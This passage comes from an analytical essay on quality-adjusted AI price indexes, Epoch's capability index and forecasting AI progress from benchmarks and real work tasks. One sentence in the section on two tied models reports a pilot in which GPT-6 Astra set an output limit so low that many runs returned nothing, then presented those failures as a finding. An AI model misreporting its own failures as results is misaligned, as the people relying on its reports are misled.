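Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", treating the AI industry as an island that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services. In 2025 it came to $251 billion in current dollars but $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about the size of the US economy. As with the computers in Jones's example, no one would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, the gains would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They regard this as an upper bound.

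### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Period | Prices covered | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each listing | January 2025 to July 2026 | All posted API prices for text and code | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Position on a stitched scale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 496 benchmarked models | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 across the six versions) |
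| OECD | Weighted average of benchmark scores | January 2024 to April 2026 | Language models on cloud price lists | About 2-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on one benchmark | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach the score | 13-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Performance tier | 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter | 35-fold per token, 16-fold after allowing for longer answers |

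The choice of deflator can affect an estimate of real output more than anything else. Using Zhu's main rate instead of the 16-fold fall in prices would reduce the estimated growth in the output of running models in 2025 from 39-fold to about fourfold.

The different periods can't explain most of the gap, since the 700-fold fall on GPQA Diamond happened over almost the same months that Zhu studied. Following the cheapest model explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell 1.6-fold a year, and the lowest price among those above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold. Prices seem to fall faster at higher capability, as Roodman and Bye found, but these rates are far below 13-fold.

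Which models each study counts probably matters more. Zhu gives every listed model the same weight, even if hardly anyone uses it. For 56 models whose 2025 usage he could recover from OpenRouter, a simpler version of the hedonic index fell 7-fold a year when models were weighted equally and about 22-fold when they were weighted by tokens. Both figures are imprecise (the interval for the weighted one runs from about 5-fold to 58-fold), and they cover only one marketplace in one year. They still suggest that a buyer who chooses widely used models gains much more than an unweighted average of listed prices shows.

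The studies also measure different prices. Zhu measures the price of a million tokens, while Roodman and Bye measure the cost of answering a question with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and number of tokens. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token and uses a tenth as many tokens, the cost per question falls 100-fold but the price per token falls only tenfold.

### Tokens, tasks and subsidies

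The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so using AI may become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token halves but an agent uses five times as many, the bill rises 2.5-fold. A higher bill does not necessarily mean a higher price at constant quality, because the agent may be doing a job that the older model could not do. As long as the older model remains on sale at the old price, nobody has to pay more for the old job.

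Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. His main estimate was a fall of 0.48 a year in logs, with an interval from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

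The cost of tokens is only part of the cost of finished work. A reader named Mira commented on Roodman and Bye's post that companies also pay for failed attempts, software that checks the results and people who approve them. Mira expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If those other costs start at 30% of the total and stay the same, even free tokens could reduce the total cost by only 70%.

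List prices also differ from what buyers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts and providers charge less for work that can wait. The prices buyers paid fell faster than Zhu's index if these discounts grew and more slowly if they shrank, but the public record doesn't show which happened.

Another reader of the post, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may reflect a subsidy. If companies charged what their models cost to run in January 2025 but only half of that cost in July 2026, prices would have halved without any technical progress. That is small compared with a 13-fold yearly fall, which compounds to 47-fold over 18 months, but it would account for most of the about 53% fall in Zhu's main index over the same period.

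Korinek and McKelvey face the same problem because they combine an estimate of computing costs with a deflator based on AI companies' prices. This works only if profit margins stay about the same. They cite evidence that companies earn a positive but modest margin on running their models, but they have little data on how it has changed. They also acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not translate into equal gains in economic value.

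### Using prices to calibrate the scale

Every quality-adjusted estimate here uses benchmark scores to determine which models count as equally good. Zhu's index therefore can't use prices to set the distances on a capability scale, because it already takes those distances from such a scale. Sraffa found a similar circularity in aggregate capital. Tracking the cheapest model is less circular because it takes only a ranking from the benchmark, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart two models are.

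One option is to value all models at the prices of a single month, as money-metric scaling does. In the example with the $2 and $8 models, a later model as capable as the large one would count as 8, or four times the small one. This only requires us to recognise equally capable models. But a model more capable than any on sale in the base month has no price from that month, so we would have to estimate its value as Hicks's reservation price. This is a problem for measuring frontier models, which are the ones people most want to measure.

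The size of a capability gap measured in money also depends on which month's prices are used. When Zhu treated his capability estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest window and 1.9 times as much in the latest. Buyers may have come to value capability less, but competition among developers could also have narrowed the price differences.

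Even perfect data on token prices would not show how much buyers value one skill relative to another, which is what a capability index most needs. Shops sell bread and phones separately, but an AI company sells mathematics, translation and coding together in one model and usually charges the same per token for all of them. An economist could try to estimate a price for each skill by regressing model prices on skills, as hedonic studies of computers do with speed and memory. But models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, so it would be hard to tell which one buyers were paying for. Cowen's proposal to weight tasks by what people would pay for each use needs data on those uses, such as what a law firm would pay to have a contract reviewed.

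## Does forecasting AI progress need a single capability number?

A stitched scale might be useful for prediction even if nobody can say what one of its points is worth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, built a talk about planning for rapid progress around a single graph, the Epoch index. The argument for using the index this way has three premises:

- Forecasts have to cover longer periods than any one benchmark lasts.
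- Benchmark scores rise together, so one number can stand in for many.
- A summary that predicts well doesn't need a natural unit.

This argument asks only that the index work, so its record matters more than its theory.

### Extrapolating the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 raw units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extended for three years, it reaches 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

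To give the 4.4 a meaning, the paper converts it to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast looks more precise on the index, where the interval is only 4.0 to 4.7, because the conversion is exponential and a small difference in score makes a large difference in weeks. The paper's formula gives 17 weeks for a score of 4.5 but only 11 weeks for 4.4. The interval in weeks also fits the formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, it runs from about 11 to 126.

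The paper also tests its method on past data, with a cutoff deliberately chosen to make the test hard. A line fitted to data from before September 2024 slightly underestimates progress over the following year, because the first reasoning models came out just after the cutoff.

Enough time has passed for a rough check of the 2028 forecast too. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, so one raw unit is about 24 points. That puts the forecast line at about 152 in October 2025 and at 165 or 166 a year later. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. So the forecast was nearly exact after one year. But in November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, about seven points above the line, or half a year's progress at the forecast rate. Epoch AI changed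 its method that month, which may explain part of the excess, since GPT-6 Astra's published score also rose, to 169.

The index can also help forecast progress on a benchmark too new to have its own trend. Suppose the best model scores 4%. If the benchmark's discrimination is 2, the model's capability is 1.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and at 0.55 units a year the best models should reach 50% in about three years. If the discrimination is 3, they should reach it in about two. But the fit estimates these parameters poorly while most scores are near zero, and a model's special strengths can make the prediction inaccurate. Where that is a serious problem, the paper suggests extrapolating the benchmark's own scores instead.

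### How much computing power better methods save

The paper's second use of the index is to estimate how fast training methods are improving. It models capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the paper compares models within three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because models in one family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average is 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units.

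Among leading models, b rises by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

This answer doesn't depend on the size of the unit. Multiplying every capability by ten would make both 0.297 and 0.168 ten times as large and leave their ratio the same. The result is a ratio of computation, which has a true zero. Stretching only the upper part of the scale would change the answer, though, because the paper estimates k mostly from models well below the frontier and applies it to models at the frontier.

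The estimate is also very uncertain. The three families give rates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from no saving to 50-fold. The 20-fold rate comes from LLaMA 3.1, where extra computation seems to add less capability, and the paper can't explain why. An index can therefore give an answer in natural units that is still too uncertain to settle the question.

### An alarm for sudden acceleration

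The third application is detecting a sudden acceleration in progress, which might happen if AI systems took over AI research. The paper simulates a world in which models' capabilities start to rise faster in a certain year while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. It generates benchmark scores from these trends, fits the index to them, and looks for a bend in the line through the leading models. If the slope increases by a large enough factor at the bend, the method reports an acceleration.

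With moderate noise, the method detects a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. Noise affects detection time more than anything else does. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level makes detection take about four times as long on average. Whether the rate of progress doubles or rises eightfold makes surprisingly little difference.

The method's weakness is false alarms. When the simulated world contains no acceleration, the method still reports one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in ten brought a real acceleration and the method never missed it, ten periods would produce, on average, one correct alarm and between three and four false ones. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag cases for investigation.

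On real data, the method finds the disputed bend of 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the factor of 2 that would have triggered an alarm. The simulations can't help settle that dispute because they assign each model a single capability, which leaves out the possibility that a new kind of model is unusually good at whatever the new benchmarks test.

### Why do the scores rise together?

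Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlations behind its index. AI companies may work separately on mathematics, coding and everything else and make sure that each release improves on all of them. Or the correlations may come from a general capability, similar to g in intelligence research.

Either a general capability or companies' priorities could explain past correlations between scores. The difference matters more to a forecaster than to someone comparing today's models, because a correlation caused by companies' priorities could end when a company decides that another field is more profitable. One caused by a general capability should persist after such a decision.

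Some evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that progress is broad. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI performance from people who do the jobs in question. The evaluations covered over 3,000 text-based work tasks drawn from the US government's database of occupations. The preliminary results show improvement across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt surges on a few.

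That supports using one number to compare generations of models, but it is weaker support for using one to predict how rival models will differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index. A software company that chose between them on the general index would have picked the weaker model for software work.

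### What makes GDP useful to forecasters

Economists' use of GDP supports the claim that a predictive summary needs no natural unit. In the United States, each percentage point of growth above the usual rate has tended to lower unemployment by roughly half a point, a pattern known as Okun's law. Federal tax revenue has mostly stayed between 15% and 20% of GDP since the 1950s, because the government taxes the wages, profits and sales that GDP adds up. Neither relationship requires households to maximise a utility function. The tax relationship doesn't require a deflator either, because revenue and GDP are both measured in current dollars.

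Forecasting GDP is useful mainly because GDP helps predict other outcomes, such as employment and tax revenue. An AI capability index would be useful in the same way if it had a stable relationship with some outcome outside the benchmarks.

The best candidate so far is METR's time horizon. On the models that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* held back for testing, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median was 62%. Two of them, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted worse than guessing the average. Six did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each of these had data for at most 13 models, about half as many as the index.

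So the aggregate predicts horizons better than a typical component does. But the paper's test models were a random sample, so many of them were older than models used in the fit, and predicting their horizons is easier than predicting those of future models. The time horizon is also a kind of test score. Epoch AI now considers METR's measure saturated, so forecasters can no longer check the relationship for the most capable models. Epoch AI hopes that someone will eventually link a point on the index to something like revenue.

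### Predicting the whole from its parts

Economists can forecast GDP by extrapolating GDP itself, or by forecasting consumption, investment and the other components separately and adding up the results.

Components can be useful in forecasting because they behave differently from one another. *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) notes that investment tends to hit bottom before GDP, while consumption picks up only when a recovery is well under way. The paper cites evidence that forecasting the components separately can produce a more accurate GDP forecast.

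The best statistical reason to look for an acceleration in an index is that an influence too weak to see in any one component can dominate the total. Suppose 100 benchmarks each respond to a common change in the pace of progress, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and also have independent fluctuations with a standard deviation of 10. The common change accounts for 4 / (4 + 100), or about 4%, of the variance of a single benchmark. Averaging all 100 reduces the variance of the independent fluctuations from 100 to 1, so the common change accounts for 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance of the average. This result depends on the fluctuations being independent. If the 100 benchmarks amounted to only three independent ones, as Vaintrob worries they might, the share would be about 11%.

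*Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) proposes a third method, which is to forecast the total directly but include its components among the predictors. To forecast inflation, for example, a statistician would use past inflation and past changes in food and energy prices, without first forecasting those prices. Hendry and Hubrich found support for this method in simulations and in US inflation data from before and after 1984. But in an earlier paper, they found that information on components improved forecasts of euro-area and US inflation only in some situations.

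They also show that a sudden shift when a forecast is made makes every method less accurate but doesn't change which one is better. Reasoning models were such a shift. Given this result, the forecast miss after September 2024 isn't a reason to replace the index with separate forecasts for each benchmark, which might have missed just as badly.

Economists can also check GDP forecasts for consistency, because adding up everyone's income has to give the same GDP as adding up all spending. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (2020) shows that forecasts of Australian GDP made from the two sides differ. It then adjusts all the forecasts together so that they match, using a least-squares method that Richard Stone and colleagues proposed in 1942. AI forecasters have no accounting rule that could show whether forecasts of 90% on a mathematics test and 40% on a coding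 test are inconsistent.

### Two tied models at work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of the leading models on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Graders marked each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, in line with their similar scores on the index.

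In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the two new models at the top of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82% in a month while that of OpenAI's best model stayed the same, even though both companies had moved up the index.

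The comparison rests on few tasks. The October round had 11, so a 17-point gap could come from just two tasks on which one model met nearly every requirement and the other almost none. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan and colleagues nevertheless call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. When two models tie on the general index, either one could still be clearly better for a particular employer.

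An average over work tasks can mislead in the same way as an index. Suppose one model meets 82% of the requirements on every task, while another meets all of them on half the tasks and 30% on the rest, for an average of 65%. The first model has the higher average but can't take over any of the work, while the second can take over half of it. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, partly because the remaining requirements may be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. When forecasting automation, it is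 more useful to know that a model has become reliable enough to take on a task like this than that it has gained a few points on any average.

### Asking about the thing itself

Lewis advises asking more specific questions where possible, and arguing from measures that bear on them directly. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, we can look at recorded incidents, insurance premiums, newly disclosed software flaws and tests of hacking ability. Each is imperfect, but people who have never heard of the Epoch index can understand a doubling of insurance premiums. Lewis finds economic indicators the least bad of the broad summaries.

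Such measures can diverge in informative ways. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Stewart cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, even though models had become better at hacking. Defenders may have improved too, or attackers may not have caught up with what the models can do. A forecast of capability alone would not have predicted that incidents would stay flat.

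Specific measures can also last longer than a typical benchmark. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Scores still have plenty of room to rise, and they are easy to interpret because they give the share of projects done to a professional standard. They still depend on which projects were included, and the newer models had better supporting software, so the models don't account for all of the gain.

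The need for an aggregate therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI progress in general has sped up since 2023 needs one, because no single benchmark covers the period and the change may be too small to see in any of them. Someone estimating how much less computation it takes to reach a given level of general capability also needs one. An index can also help measure how far one group of developers trails another, which requires only the models' ranking and release dates. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model matches the cybersecurity scores of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. Rescaling the scores would not change that lag as long as their order stayed the same. But the figure applies only to cybersecurity, and Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may concentrate on a few fields such as coding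 and fall further behind elsewhere, which a general index could hide.

Component scores are better than a general index for answering questions about a particular job, a particular danger or a choice between two current models. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do Epoch AI's graphic design should follow AI's scores on graphic design. The general index can still be one of several predictors in that forecast, much as Hendry and Hubrich's method uses past inflation alongside food and energy prices. If the index makes the forecasts more accurate, it is worth including even without a natural unit.
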